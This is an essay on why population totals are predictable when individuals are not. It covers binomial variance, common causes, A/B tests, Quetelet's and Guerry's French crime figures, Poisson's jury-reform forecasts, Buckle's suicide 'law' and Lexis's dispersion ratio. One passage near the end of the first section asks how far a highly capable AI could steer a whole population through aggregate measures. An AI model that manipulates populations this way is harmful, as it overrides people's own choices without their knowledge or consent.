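# Statistical regularities of mass human behavior, from Quetelet to online experiments

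## How a population can be predictable when its members are not

Many human acts that nobody can predict individually occur in nearly constant numbers across a large population. No one can say which residents of a country will marry, steal or die in a road accident next year, yet last year's totals are usually a fair guide to next year's. Nineteenth-century writers called such counts moral statistics, and the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet made them famous with figures from the French criminal courts. Insurers, governments and internet companies now depend on the same regularity, and many of them also try to change the totals. A total, rate or average over a population is an aggregate. A law, default setting or ranking rule that changes an aggregate without selecting individuals is an aggregate lever.

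### Why individual differences cancel

Suppose that each of N people has the same chance p of doing a certain thing this year, and that they are independent, meaning that knowing what one of them did gives no information about what any other will do. The expected count of people who do it is then Np. Each person's yes-or-no outcome has a variance (the average squared distance from its mean) of p(1−p). Variances of independent quantities add because, on average, their deviations neither reinforce nor offset each other, so the count has a variance of Np(1−p). The standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the variance, or √(Np(1−p)).

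If a million people each have an independent 1% chance of doing something in a given year, the expected count is 10,000 and the standard deviation is √9,900, or just under 100. In about 95% of years, the count would fall between 9,800 and 10,200. In a village of 100 people with the same chances, the expected count is 1 and the standard deviation is also about 1, so the forecast is nearly worthless. For any one person, the best guess is that they won't act, which is right 99% of the time but wrong for all of the roughly 10,000 people in the million who do.

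This is the law of large numbers at work. Seneta (2013), in *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers*, traces it to a theorem of the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli, which appeared in print in 1713. Bernoulli proved that with enough independent trials the observed proportion will, with a probability as close to certainty as one likes, lie as close as one likes to the underlying chance. "Enough" has a definite size. In Bernoulli's own numerical example the underlying chance is 60%, and by bounds that Pafnuty Chebyshev published in 1846, 12,242 trials suffice for odds of 1,000 to 1 that the observed proportion lies within 2 percentage points of it. (A percentage point is the unit for a difference between two percentages: from 50% to 52% is 2 points.)

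The French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson named the law of large numbers in 1837 and extended it to trials with unequal chances. Human populations need this extension because people differ. Differences in their chances do not make the total less predictable. If half of the million people have a 2% chance of acting and the other half have none, the expected count is still 10,000, with an SD of 99. If 10,000 people were certain to act and everyone else certain not to, the SD would be zero. A steady count is therefore compatible both with a population in which everyone has the same chance of acting and with one in which each person's conduct is already settled.

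### When everyone's chances move together

A population's total can be predictable even when its members have different chances of doing something, as long as they act independently. A common cause such as a recession, a hot summer or an epidemic makes the total harder to predict, because it shifts many people's chances at once and their differences no longer cancel.

Return to the million people and let the chance itself vary between years, around an average of 1%, with an SD of 0.05 percentage points. In most years it will lie between 0.9% and 1.1%, which looks harmless. But 0.05% of a million is 500 people. The variance from the common cause, 500 squared or 250,000, adds to the 9,900 from independent chance, and the square root of the sum is about 510. A wobble that would be hard to notice in any one life has made the total five times as variable. A larger population hardly helps:

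| Population | Expected cases | SD, independent chance only | SD with the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 (10% of the count) | 11 (11%) |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 510 (5.1%) |
| 100 million | 1 million | 995 (0.1%) | 50,010 (5.0%) |

The independent part of the spread grows with the square root of the population, while the common part grows in proportion to the population, so the relative spread never falls below 5%. Most of the remaining forecasting problem is predicting the common cause. A forecaster who knew this year's chance exactly would again have an error of about 100 cases in the population of one million.

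The French statistician Irénée-Jules Bienaymé had a model of this kind in 1839. According to Seneta, he arrived at it by misunderstanding Poisson. Both men imagined several possible causes, each with its own probability of success. In the scheme Poisson stressed most, a new cause is chosen at random for each trial, so the result is the same as if every trial had the average probability. In Bienaymé's, the same cause applies to a whole set of trials. Hot and cool summers would cancel out if each person had a different one, but everyone in a country gets roughly the same summer. Later statisticians tested for this difference by dividing the observed spread of a series by the spread that independent chance alone would give. The result is known as the dispersion ratio, which is about 5 here.

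Insurers face the same limit. *Pricing Life Insurance under Stochastic Mortality via the Instantaneous Sharpe Ratio* (2007) separates the risk that shrinks as a company sells more policies from the "systematic (that is, common) risk" that remains however many it sells, because the death rate itself is uncertain. *Stochastic mortality models* (2019) proves a law of large numbers for people who share a changing death rate but are otherwise independent. It calls this assumption "relatively innocent" if large epidemics are ignored, which is a considerable exception.

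### Four claims about a rate

At least four claims lie between "this rate is predictable" and "this rate is controllable", and they are easy to overlook. Suppose officials want to reduce the 10,000 yearly cases and are considering sending everyone a warning letter.

1. The level of the rate is stable: without any letter, next year's count will again be near 10,000.
2. Officials can measure the effect of a change: having sent the letter, they can find out how many cases it prevented.
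3. Someone can forecast the effect: that number is available, at least roughly, before anyone has tried the letter.
4. Officials can steer the rate: if they want 8,000 cases, they can find measures that bring the count to 8,000 and hold it there.

A stable rate does not show how an intervention would change it. The rate may be steady because nothing has influenced it or because something counteracts every influence, and the yearly record looks the same in both cases. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) distinguishes prediction, which maps known features of the world onto other features, from counterfactual prediction, which concerns what would happen if the world were different. Among patients with heart failure, an earlier hospital stay may be a useful predictor of death, but this does not imply that hospitals should stop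 admitting people. In practice the two tasks overlap because institutions act on their forecasts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and Zhou, 2025) points out that software built to predict outcomes for individuals amounts to a policy intervention once it is in use.

An effect measured at one time and place may not hold at another. *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (2024) explains that a forecast also requires people to respond to given conditions as they did in the past, and requires the forecaster to project the conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect. A letter that worked when jobs were plentiful may do less in a recession, so the forecaster also has to predict whether there will be a recession.

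Steering a population is even more demanding, though less so in one respect. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) borrows a warning from control engineering that a model can predict a system well and still be too poor to control it, because the controller's own actions can push the system into a region where the model's errors grow very large. It cites a class project where this happened. It also raises the question of who would carry out an intervention in a society, and with what resources and information. A thermostat, however, holds a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast, by measuring the temperature and correcting it. *Chaos in Humans* (2023), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes the general point that an unpredictable system may still be controllable if someone can correct its course before the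 deviation grows large. Officials who can count cases every month and adjust the letter may therefore manage with a bad forecast, but they need a good one if they get only one attempt or see the results years later.

### Measuring an effect

An effect on one person is a comparison between two outcomes, only one of which happens. In a textbook example from *Problem of causal inference*, a patient called Joyce would live another four years with the standard treatment and one year with a new operation. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors see her live four years, but they can't learn how long she would have lived after the operation, however much data they collect on her. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

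Randomised comparison avoids the problem by setting aside Joyce's individual case and estimating an average. An experimenter splits people into two groups by lot, applies the change to one group and compares the average outcomes. Online companies call this an A/B test. Because chance alone decides who goes where, the only systematic difference between the groups is the change. The difference between their averages is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average effect, the mean difference in outcome that the change makes across the population. Hernán and colleagues stress that randomisation yields this average effect "in the absence of detailed causal knowledge" of the system. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (2018) lists two assumptions behind the method, that there is only one version of the change and that what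 happens to one user does not affect another. The second is doubtful wherever people talk to each other.

Chance still leaves some error in the estimate. The standard error measures its typical size. For a difference between two proportions p₁ and p₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, it is √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂). *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) describes a doctor who planned to test a drug on 126 coronavirus patients, 63 in each group. The standard error could be as large as 8.9 percentage points. By the usual criterion, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is 2.8 times the standard error, so the trial could reliably detect only an improvement in survival of about 25 points or more. The doctor thought 25 points was a conservative guess at the drug's effect. Detecting a 2-point effect on a rate near 50% requires about 9,800 people per group,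 which is why the study of small effects has moved to organisations with very many users.

Randomisation also deals with common causes, so long as they act on both groups alike. Suppose the warning letter cuts the yearly chance from 1% to 0.9%, or 1,000 fewer cases in the million. If officials send it to everyone and compare this year with last year, they cannot easily detect the effect, because the count typically changes by about 720 cases from year to year and would fall by 1,000 about one year in twelve without any letter. If they send it to a random half instead, whatever else raises or lowers the rate that year affects both halves and cancels out when they are compared. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.02 percentage points, and the effect of 0.1 points is five times that. Officials can therefore measure the letter's effect on the rate even if they cannot forecast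 the rate itself well.

### What an average effect leaves open

If an experiment raises the share of people who click on a link from 50% to 52%, everyone's chance of clicking may have risen by 2 percentage points, or 2% of people may have switched from not clicking to clicking while the other 98% were unaffected. The total number of clicks in each group would be the same in both cases.

Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with the doctor's trial. If survival rises from 30% to 55%, the drug may save 250 of every 1,000 patients and make no difference to the other 750, of whom 300 would live and 450 would die either way. Survival would rise by the same amount if the drug saved 350 patients and killed 100.

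Kallus (2022) showed in *What's the Harm?* that, with no further information about the people, the largest share who could have gone from clicking to not clicking is the smaller of two numbers: the share who click under the old version and the share who do not click under the new one. For a rise from 50% to 52%, those numbers are 50% and 48%, so anywhere from none to 48% of users could have gone from clicking to not clicking, while enough others went the opposite way to leave a net gain of 2 points. A bigger experiment of the same kind would not narrow this range.

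An experimenter who knows facts about the users can compute the average effect separately for narrower groups, such as the young and the old, or new and long-standing customers. *Causal Inference* (2025) calls this the conditional average treatment effect. It is still an average within each group. Under assumptions that Gelman and colleagues consider reasonable, estimating how an effect differs between groups takes 16 times as many people as estimating the effect itself.

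Someone who cares only about the total can skip that expense until they need to predict the effect in another population. If an intervention works by changing a few people's behavior a lot, its average effect depends on how common such people are, and it will be smaller in a city with proportionally fewer of them. The average effect also depends on reach, the share of the population that the intervention touches. If one person in ten opens a letter, a 2-point effect on those who open it is a 0.2-point effect on the city.

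*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) suggests that if some human behavior is inherently unpredictable, individuals might be harder to manipulate, even for an AI far more capable than any person. How far could such an AI still steer a whole population, using measures that affect everyone, without predicting what any one person will do?

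## Crime totals and jury verdicts in France, 1825 to 1835

In 1825 the French Ministry of Justice began collecting statistics on its criminal courts. Chief prosecutors filled in a standard report every three months, and the ministry checked the parts against one another and published each year's totals as the *Compte général de l'administration de la justice criminelle*. A researcher studying earlier years would have had to search the registry of every district. By 1828 the reports gave the sex, age and schooling of the accused as well as the charge and the verdict.

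Adolphe Quetelet came to these figures from astronomy. He had gone to Paris to study its observatory, and there he met the mathematicians Laplace, Fourier and Poisson. Astronomers find a star's position by averaging many imperfect measurements, so that the errors largely cancel. Quetelet thought the same procedure would work on people. Sawyer Sylvester, who translated Quetelet's *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages* (1831) into English in 1984, suspects that Quetelet applied his method outside astronomy partly because Brussels took so long to build the observatory it had promised him.

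### Quetelet's totals

Quetelet reported that French criminal courts tried 7,000 to 7,300 people each year and convicted 61 in every 100. He rounded the yearly totals, which range from 6,929 to 7,396 in his table for 1826 to 1829 and average 7,171. He put the population at 32 million, which makes one accused person for every 4,463 inhabitants, or odds of 1 to 4,462 that a given Frenchman would be accused within a year.

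Those odds varied by sex and even more by place. Quetelet counted four men for every woman among the accused, so if the sexes were equally numerous, a man's chance of being accused was about 1 in 2,800 and a woman's about 1 in 11,000. The lawyer André-Michel Guerry studied the same reports independently and published his *Essay on the Moral Statistics of France* in 1833. He found one person accused of a crime against the person for every 2,199 inhabitants in Corsica, and one for every 37,014 in the poor department of Creuse.

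Quetelet defined a "propensity for crime" as the probability that people in similar circumstances would commit a crime. He granted that it sounds absurd to call one man five-thirds as inclined to steal as another. Both men might steal nothing during the period of observation, and either might change in that time, but large groups commit enough thefts to count. Over four years, about five men aged 21 to 25 came to trial for theft for every three aged 35 to 40. The two age groups were about equally large, so Quetelet put their propensities at five to three.

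Quetelet used the same reasoning to construct the average man, an imaginary person with a nation's average height, weight and propensity for crime. He compared the average man to the center of gravity of a body. He called the project social physics, and in a preface to the 1842 English edition of *A Treatise on Man and the Development of His Faculties* he insisted that its laws would never hold for isolated individuals, just as a mortality table can't be used to predict when a particular man will die.

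Quetelet explained the averages by dividing causes into constant and accidental ones. Accidental causes, such as a quarrel in a bar or an unlocked door, differ from person to person and cancel out across thousands of people. The effects of constant causes, such as age, sex and season, remain visible. Crimes against the person peaked in June and crimes against property in December, and the propensity for crime was highest at about age 25. A shared cause, such as a slump or a bad harvest, fits neither category well, because it affects many people at once and then passes.

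The regularity of manslaughter impressed Quetelet most, because these killings usually followed unplanned brawls. The courts counted 241, 234, 227 and 231 cases from 1826 to 1829. He added that the killers used the same weapons in the same proportions. That holds for rifles, which accounted for 47 to 54 cases a year, but not for rarer methods. Killings by kicks and punches, for example, numbered 28, 12, 21 and 23.

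Quetelet wrote before seeing the report for 1830. He assumed the year would resemble the previous four and forecast about 7,170 accused and 61 convictions per 100. The actual figures were 6,962 and 59.3, although France had a revolution that year. An error of 3% is good for a forecast that used no information about individuals and no theory of crime beyond that assumption. He was less careful with his general rule. If the figures changed while France seemed unchanged, he would conclude that he had missed some cause, so no count could contradict the rule.

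### Recorded crime and actual crime

Courts could count only the crimes that came before them. Quetelet dealt with this by assuming that recorded crime was a nearly fixed share of all crime. Without that assumption, he wrote, every conclusion yet drawn from criminal statistics would be "false and absurd". He put the share close to one for murder, because people seldom disappear unnoticed, but thought it could be very small for theft. Each share would stay the same from year to year as long as police activity, criminals' skill at hiding and victims' readiness to complain did not change.

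Quetelet inferred from the steady number of recorded crimes that a fixed share of all crimes was recorded, which is close to circular. If the number of crimes rose by a quarter while the recorded share fell by a fifth, the recorded total would not change. Legislators could also change the total without changing anyone's conduct. Poisson's *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases* (1837) mentions that in 1833 France moved many kinds of case from the assize courts, which tried serious crimes before a jury, to lower courts. The number accused at the assizes fell from 7,555 to 6,964.

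Guerry counted the accused rather than the convicted because he worried about the gap between crimes and convictions. Juries acquitted more than three-quarters of the people accused of arson, even though hardly anyone doubted that the fires had been set deliberately. Arson carried the death penalty, and jurors who thought a punishment too harsh could avoid it by acquitting.

Guerry also divided France into five regions and found that each contributed nearly the same share of the country's crime every year. The north, for example, accounted for 41% to 44% of crimes against property from 1825 to 1830. He thought that nobody could have predicted harvests or tax receipts more precisely. However, regional shares can stay steady while total crime changes. If a recession raised crime by 20% in every region, the shares would stay the same.

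### Could the toll be lowered?

Quetelet thought that crime could be reduced. He described prisons, prison hulks and scaffolds as a budget that the nation paid with "frightening regularity", and urged his readers to lower it. In a passage of 1835, which the history-of-mathematics archive MacTutor reprints in *Adolphe Quetelet on crime* (2006), he wrote that society prepares the ground for crimes and the criminal is its instrument. He found this comforting because it meant that a society could improve its people by changing its institutions, habits and education. Some readers took the steady totals as a denial of free will, a dispute that the historian Henry Thomas Buckle reopened in the 1850s. Quetelet replied that legislators, philosophers and priests already assume that they can influence conduct, and that his figures gave them better reason to think so, though he warned that the effects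 would be slow.

Quetelet could not name a change that would reduce crime by a known amount. Many people expected schooling to reduce it, but the figures did not support this. Guerry found that 33% of young army conscripts in the south could read and write, against 25% in the center of France, yet the south had twice as many people accused of crimes against the person in proportion to its population. The east had the most literate conscripts, at 53%, and its crime rate lay between the other two. Quetelet also concluded that schooling mattered much less than people supposed. Poverty in itself did not seem to lead to crime either, since Creuse was among the poorest departments and had very little crime. He suspected that sudden falls from comfort into misery did, but he could not measure their effect.

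Regions differ in many ways besides schooling, so these comparisons cannot show how more schools would have affected crime in any one of them. Quetelet had good evidence for the first of the four claims about a rate, that its level was stable, but his hope of reducing crime depended on the other three.

### Poisson's table

Verdicts offered a better test than crimes, because legislators changed the rules for juries on known dates. Poisson collected the figures in *Note sur la proportion des condamnations prononcées par les jurys* (1837). For the six years before the first change they were:

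| Year | Accused | Convicted | Share convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 6,652 | 4,037 | 60.7% |
| 1826 | 6,988 | 4,348 | 62.2% |
| 1827 | 6,929 | 4,236 | 61.1% |
| 1828 | 7,396 | 4,551 | 61.5% |
| 1829 | 7,373 | 4,475 | 60.7% |
| 1830 | 6,962 | 4,130 | 59.3% |
| All six years | 42,300 | 25,777 | 60.9% |

(The note prints 4,136 convictions for 1830, but Poisson's own percentage for that year and the six-year total in his book both require 4,130.)

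The national conviction rate stayed within two percentage points of its average. Rates in single courts varied much more. The Paris court tried about 800 people a year, far more than most, and its conviction rate still ranged from 60% to 71%. Poisson explained that a single court had too few cases for the irregularities to balance out.

The conviction rate also depended heavily on whether judges or juries decided the case. In the Low Countries, where the French code applied but judges decided without a jury, the courts convicted about 85 in 100 of the accused in 1826 and 1827. Quetelet declined to guess whether the judges were more severe or the prosecutors more careful about whom they charged. Belgium restored juries in mid-1831. By Poisson's figures, the share of the accused who were acquitted rose from about 17% under the judges to between 39% and 41% in each year from 1832 to 1834, almost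 the same as in France. The return of juries is the obvious explanation, although Belgium had also gone through a revolution in between.

### The change from seven votes to eight

Until 1831 a French jury of twelve could convict by seven votes to five, but a verdict that close required the five judges of the assize court to intervene. The ministry counted 1,911 of these interventions in 26,883 cases from 1826 to 1830, or 7.11%. In 1831 a new law required at least eight votes for a conviction and abolished the intervention.

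Suppose that jurors went on voting exactly as before. Defendants with eight or more votes against them would still lose, while those with exactly seven would now go free. The new conviction rate would therefore be the old rate minus the share convicted by seven votes:

60.93% − 7.11% = 53.82%

In 1831 the juries convicted 4,098 of 7,606 accused, or 53.88%.

Poisson published this calculation in 1837, six years after the event, but used only numbers from before the reform. The agreement was partly luck. If verdicts were independent, chance alone would typically move the rate for 7,606 defendants by about 0.6 percentage points (√(0.54 × 0.46 / 7,606)), ten times the actual error. Poisson also had to assume that seven-to-five verdicts were as common per defendant as per case, because the ministry had counted only cases. The judges had sided with the jury's minority in 314 of the 1,911 close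 verdicts. If the official total of convictions already left those defendants out, he should have subtracted 5.9% and forecast about 55.0%, still a useful forecast, about one point from the outcome.

He could make it because the new rule applied to votes jurors were already casting, and because the ministry had counted the cases it would affect. He did not need to know who the defendants were, why some jurors doubted their guilt or which jurors were lenient, but he had to assume that jurors would not change their behavior in response to the rule. A juror who knew that seven votes were no longer enough to convict might argue harder for a conviction or give up sooner. The result for 1831 suggests that such reactions were small or cancelled out.

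The conviction rate fell from 47.8% to 36.3% for crimes against the person, but only from 65.6% to 60.3% for crimes against property. The drop was larger for crimes against the person because juries were more often divided over them, so more verdicts were close.

### Extenuating circumstances

The method could not predict the effect of the next reform. From 1832 a jury could find extenuating circumstances, which reduced the penalty. Poisson expected this to make convictions easier, because juries had been known to acquit to avoid a harsh sentence. But he could not say by how much, and wrote that only experience could show it.

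The conviction rate rose from 53.9% in 1831 to an average of 59.2% over the next three years, undoing about three-quarters of the fall that the eight-vote rule had caused. The rate again rose more for crimes against the person, from 36.3% to 46.0% in 1832 and 1833, than for crimes against property, from 60.3% to 64.0%.

To compute this in advance, Poisson would have needed to know how many jurors who voted to acquit would have voted to convict if the penalty had been lighter. He would also have needed to know how those jurors were spread among the juries, because one more vote to convict changes the verdict for a defendant with seven votes against him but not for one with ten. No court had recorded this, since the lighter penalty did not yet exist. France introduced the rule everywhere at once, not in a random half of the courts, so Poisson could only compare the years before and after. The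 rise was far too large to be due to chance, but Poisson remarked of such comparisons in general that a calculation can show that some cause has changed without showing which one.

In September 1835 legislators changed the rules again, restoring the seven-vote majority, making the jurors' ballot secret and keeping the provision for extenuating circumstances. Poisson reasoned that if seven-vote convictions were still 7.11% of the total, the conviction rate would rise to 59.24% + 7.11% = 66.35%. This time he refused to rely on the sum, because he had measured the 7.11% before that provision existed, and secrecy might alter how jurors voted.

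He needed to know how many defendants juries were now acquitting with exactly seven votes to convict, but nobody had that figure. The mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot pointed out in *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (1843) that French law never allowed juries to reveal how the votes had split in an acquittal. It was therefore possible to work out from the old records which defendants a stricter rule would acquit, but not from the new records which additional defendants a looser rule would convict.

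### Juries that had to agree

Poisson also had a more ambitious model, meant to cover any size of jury and any majority. Let k be the probability, before the trial, that the accused ought to be convicted, and u the probability that a juror votes correctly. If the jurors vote independently, the chance that exactly seven of twelve vote to convict is

792 × [k u⁷(1−u)⁵ + (1−k) u⁵(1−u)⁷],

where 792 is the number of ways to choose seven jurors from twelve. A similar formula gives the chance of seven votes or more. Poisson set the two formulas equal to the observed rates of about 7% and 61% and solved for the two unknowns, which gave k = 0.64 and u = 0.75. The equations have a second solution, k = 0.36 and u = 0.25, in which jurors are usually wrong. He rejected it for ordinary courts but thought that it might suit the tribunals of the French Revolution.

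With the first pair of values, twelve jurors voting independently would all agree in only about 3 cases in 100. English law required unanimity in every case, yet English juries convicted about 71% of the accused between 1832 and 1836. Poisson recognized that some jurors must give up their own opinion so that the jury can reach a verdict. The assumption of independent voting is therefore a poor way to predict the effect of raising the requirement from seven votes to twelve. The subtraction for 1831 works however much jurors influenced one another, provided that they did so to the same extent under both rules.

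### A total that quadrupled

England also supplied the clearest warning against treating such totals as constants. Poisson took these figures for England and Wales from official documents:

| Period | Accused | Share convicted | Sentenced to death | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1805–1811 | under 35,000 | just under 60% | not given | not given |
| 1812–1818 | 64,538 | 63.6% | 5,802 | 636 |
| 1819–1825 | 93,718 | 67.7% | 7,770 | 579 |
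| 1826–1832 | 127,910 | 70.5% | 9,729 | 414 |

The number of accused grew from about 5,000 a year in the first period to 20,829 in 1832. For the next four years it stayed between about 20,000 and 22,500, while the conviction rate stayed within one percentage point of 71.3%. Poisson suggested that the growing number of accused had made jurors more severe until the growth stopped, but he offered no test of this.

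All of this is consistent with his law of large numbers, which he stated for causes that vary irregularly and do not drift in one direction. But a forecaster has to know in advance whether the causes will drift, and a few steady years are weak evidence that they won't. Someone who used Quetelet's method in England at the end of 1811, and projected the average of the previous seven years, would have expected at most 35,000 accused over the next seven, but the courts recorded 64,538. The forecaster also could not have told from the counts whether more people were committing crimes or the authorities were prosecuting a larger share of those who did.

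## What steady rates prove: the free-will dispute and Lexis's test

Quetelet thought his totals gave legislators a reason to act, but the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle thought they proved something about the human will. Buckle wanted to make history a science with laws as firm as those of physics, and he began his *History of Civilization in England* (1857) with statistics of crime, marriage and suicide as evidence that such laws exist. The Information Philosopher, a website on the free-will problem, reprints his argument.

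### Buckle's law of suicide

Buckle's main example was suicide, because no other recorded offence seemed to depend so completely on one person. Murder and robbery victims fight back, and accomplices urge thieves on, but someone who attempts suicide usually acts alone, and the police can do little to prevent it. Yet about 240 people killed themselves in London every year. Buckle concluded that social conditions fix the total, so that "a certain number of persons must put an end to their own life". In his view, special laws determine who those people are, but the combined effect of these laws must match the total set by the larger social law. He called the larger law irresistible, and thought that neither love of life nor fear of the next world could even check it.

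He made the same point about forgetfulness. The post offices of London and Paris had published the number of letters people posted without an address, and the proportion was nearly the same every year. He also wrote that marriages depended on wages and the price of corn and had no connection with personal feelings.

Buckle asked his readers to grant only that people act from motives and that motives have causes, so that anyone who knew all the causes could predict every act. He rejected predestination as firmly as free will, and he limited the law of suicide to periods in which society does not change much. He did not make the fatalist claim that society has a quota to fill, so that if a friend talks one person out of suicide in March, someone else must take that person's place by December. Still, five years of yearly suicide counts between 213 and 266 were weak support for the words "must"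 and "irresistible."

### Replies from Germany and Russia

In an 1864 book, the economist Adolph Wagner came close to the fatalist reading. According to Lücke's *The German controversy on the methods of moral statistics*, Wagner inferred from the regularity of the whole that individual acts must be regular too. He borrowed Quetelet's image of a chalk circle, which looks like scattered grains from close up and like a perfect curve from a distance. In his view, individuals had only the narrow freedom of the grains. The main causes of their conduct lay outside them, in climate, harvests, social conditions and custom, and personal motives were accidental disturbances that cancelled out.

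Even Wagner wrote that deliberate action could change the conditions behind the totals, slowly but lastingly, and that the practical task was to remove the causes of crime. He later judged his book too mechanistic.

Georg Friedrich Knapp, another economist, found a flaw in Wagner's inference. He wrote in 1871 that equal effects year after year reveal "nothing but the continued existence of equally strong causes", and those causes may be inside people or outside them. Knapp attributed the steady totals to people's motives, an explanation he took from the philosopher and mathematician Moritz Wilhelm Drobisch. In this account, people have similar motives, and most motives arise from circumstances that change little from year to year, so similar numbers of people decide to marry or to steal. Knapp also objected that a few similar years do not establish a law.

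Their colleague Gustav Schmoller complained that Quetelet had left people the freedom of a chained animal that can move a foot or two. He thought people who grow up in the same culture develop similar principles, and that when they act on those principles their behavior is regular without being forced. This may explain why most people do not steal, but it is a strange explanation for why the number of thefts stays steady.

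In 1902 the Moscow mathematician Pavel Nekrasov, a devout Orthodox Christian, reversed Buckle's argument by treating steady totals as a sign of free will. According to Seneta's *Statistical Regularity and Free Will* (2003), Nekrasov saw the independence of individuals as the prime cause of statistical regularity. If people choose freely, one person's choice does not determine another's, so their differences cancel out and the total stays steady.

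Nekrasov was right that independence is enough to produce a steady total, but it is not necessary. In 1906 his opponent Andrei Markov used what are now called Markov chains to show that averages can also settle down when each trial depends on the one before. Independence does not require free will either, since radioactive atoms have none and still decay independently of one another at a very steady rate.

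### Why a steady total compels nobody

Suppose someone rolls a die 600 times. The expected number of sixes is 100, and the count will usually be within 20 of that. If only 70 sixes have come up after 500 rolls, the best forecast for the last 100 rolls is still about 17, because earlier rolls don't affect later ones. The final count will probably be near 87, which is low but within the usual range.

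The same reasoning applies to suicide in London. If 100 people have killed themselves by the end of June instead of the usual 120, independent chance implies about 120 more by the end of December, for a total of 220, while a quota of 240 implies 140 more. Only the quota would put pressure on the people still alive, and Buckle had no evidence for it. His yearly totals stayed within a certain range, but independent events would produce that too.

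Buckle's reasons for being surprised at the steady suicide figures help to explain them. He stressed that each suicide is an isolated act, without accomplices or opponents. If so, suicides are close to independent, and their total should be steadier than that of riots or gang robberies. The unaddressed letters are an even clearer case, because one Londoner's forgetfulness presumably has no effect on another's.

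The Information Philosopher comments that Buckle might more reasonably have concluded that individual acts are random, but that does not follow either. Each suicide may have been the inevitable result of one person's illness, debts and temperament. As long as such causes affected different people independently, the yearly total would have looked the same as if the acts were random. The totals therefore cannot show whether individual acts have sufficient causes, and Buckle's determinism may still be true. But they do not support the idea that the total itself compels anyone.

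Buckle's own figures also count against an irresistible law. London had 266 suicides in 1846, and he attributed the high number to a panic over railway shares. The number fell to 213 in 1849. If a financial panic can raise the total, the total depends on circumstances, some of which can be changed.

### Lexis's ratio

Wagner and others had calculated how far yearly figures strayed from their average, but none of these writers had a standard for judging whether a deviation was large or small. Wilhelm Lexis, a German economist trained in mathematics, supplied one in the late 1870s with the dispersion ratio, which compares the observed spread with the spread that independent chance events would produce.

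In Poisson's figures for the French courts from 1825 to 1830, for example, the number of people accused averaged 7,050 a year, with an SD of 286. (For so short a series, statisticians calculate the SD by dividing the sum of the squared deviations by one less than the number of years, then taking the square root.) For a rare act, independent chance would produce an SD close to the square root of the expected count, and √7,050 is 84. The ratio of the observed SD to the expected one is 286/84, or 3.4.

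For the conviction rate, the expected SD is √(p(1−p)/n), with p = 0.609 and n = 7,050 defendants a year, which gives 0.58 percentage points. The observed SD is 0.98 points, so the ratio is 1.7. The same calculation works for Buckle's suicides and for the manslaughters that had impressed Quetelet so much:

| Series | Yearly average | Observed SD | SD from chance alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
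| People accused in France, 1825–1830 | 7,050 | 286 | 84 | 3.4 |
| Share convicted in France, 1825–1830 | 60.9% | 0.98 points | 0.58 points | 1.7 |
| Suicides in London, 1846–1850 | 242 | 21.3 | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| Manslaughters in France, 1826–1829 | 233 | 5.9 | 15.3 | 0.4 |

If the ratio is near 1, independent chance can account for the variation. A ratio well above 1 suggests that something moved many people's chances together. Lexis could also estimate the size of that common movement, because the variance it causes adds to the variance from chance. For the accused, it is √(286² − 84²), or 273 people, about 4% of the average. It is easy to see why Quetelet called such steady totals constant, but the movement is more than three times what chance would produce.

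With so few years of data, the ratio is uncertain. If the chance of conviction had never changed, six years would still give a ratio of 1.7 or more about one time in 70. For the London suicides, five years would give 1.4 or more about one time in nine, so those figures are compatible with pure chance. The manslaughters varied less than expected by chance, but four years would show that little variation about one time in 14, and Quetelet had picked them out of many series because they were so regular.

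Not all historians define the ratio the same way. Sheynin (2008), in *Bortkiewicz' Alleged Discovery*, divides one SD by the other and calls the result Q. Armatte (2010), in *Statut de la Dispersion*, describes Q² as a ratio of variances, which is equivalent. But Hertz, in *Lexis, Wilhelm*, uses Q for the ratio of variances, and Heiss (1968), in an article also titled *Lexis, Wilhelm*, compares variances too. By their definition, the first two ratios in the table would be 11.6 and 2.8.

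### Steadier than chance

Lexis saw that a ratio clearly below 1 would be the surprising result, because it would mean that the cases were connected in some way that kept the total steady.

He gave school attendance as an example. If schooling is voluntary, the share of children who attend may vary as much as chance would produce, or more. But if a government enforces a compulsory schooling law, a drop in attendance one year leads to stricter enforcement the next, and the share can vary less than chance alone would produce. The size of an army is similarly steady if the law fixes it at 2% of the male population, but not if the army depends on volunteers.

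This makes the fatalist reading testable. If society had a quota of suicides or crimes and filled it, yearly totals would vary less than they would if the events were independent. Lexis found no series that steady among the ordinary figures for population, crime and suicide. His student Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz concluded in a 1904 review, which Sheynin (2019) translated in *Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz. The Theory of Population and Moral Statistics*, that earlier writers had marvelled too much at the constancy of these numbers. The steadiest varied about as much as draws of black and white balls from an urn, and most varied more.

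Lasting differences between people's chances of doing something lower the ratio, so a ratio below 1 does not always need a law to explain it. For rare acts, though, the effect is usually tiny.

One series did look far too steady. A doctoral student at Freiburg, where Lexis taught, noticed that French stillbirths in every year from 1831 to 1840 included between 1.4480 and 1.4481 boys for every girl, and took this for an extraordinary accident. Lexis checked the table, which came from an international collection that Quetelet had helped to edit, and found the same ratio in every year back to 1800. France had only begun to count stillbirths regularly in 1841, and somebody had calculated the earlier numbers from the averages for 1841 to 1845.

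### Which series behaved like pure chance

The sex ratio at birth came closest to matching draws from an urn. Lexis took the monthly ratios for 34 Prussian districts over two years, 816 figures in all, and found that they varied about as much as they would by chance. In the district of Stralsund, with about 630 births a month, the number of boys per 1,000 girls ranged from 930 to 1,292 within three years, and even that range was no wider than chance would produce.

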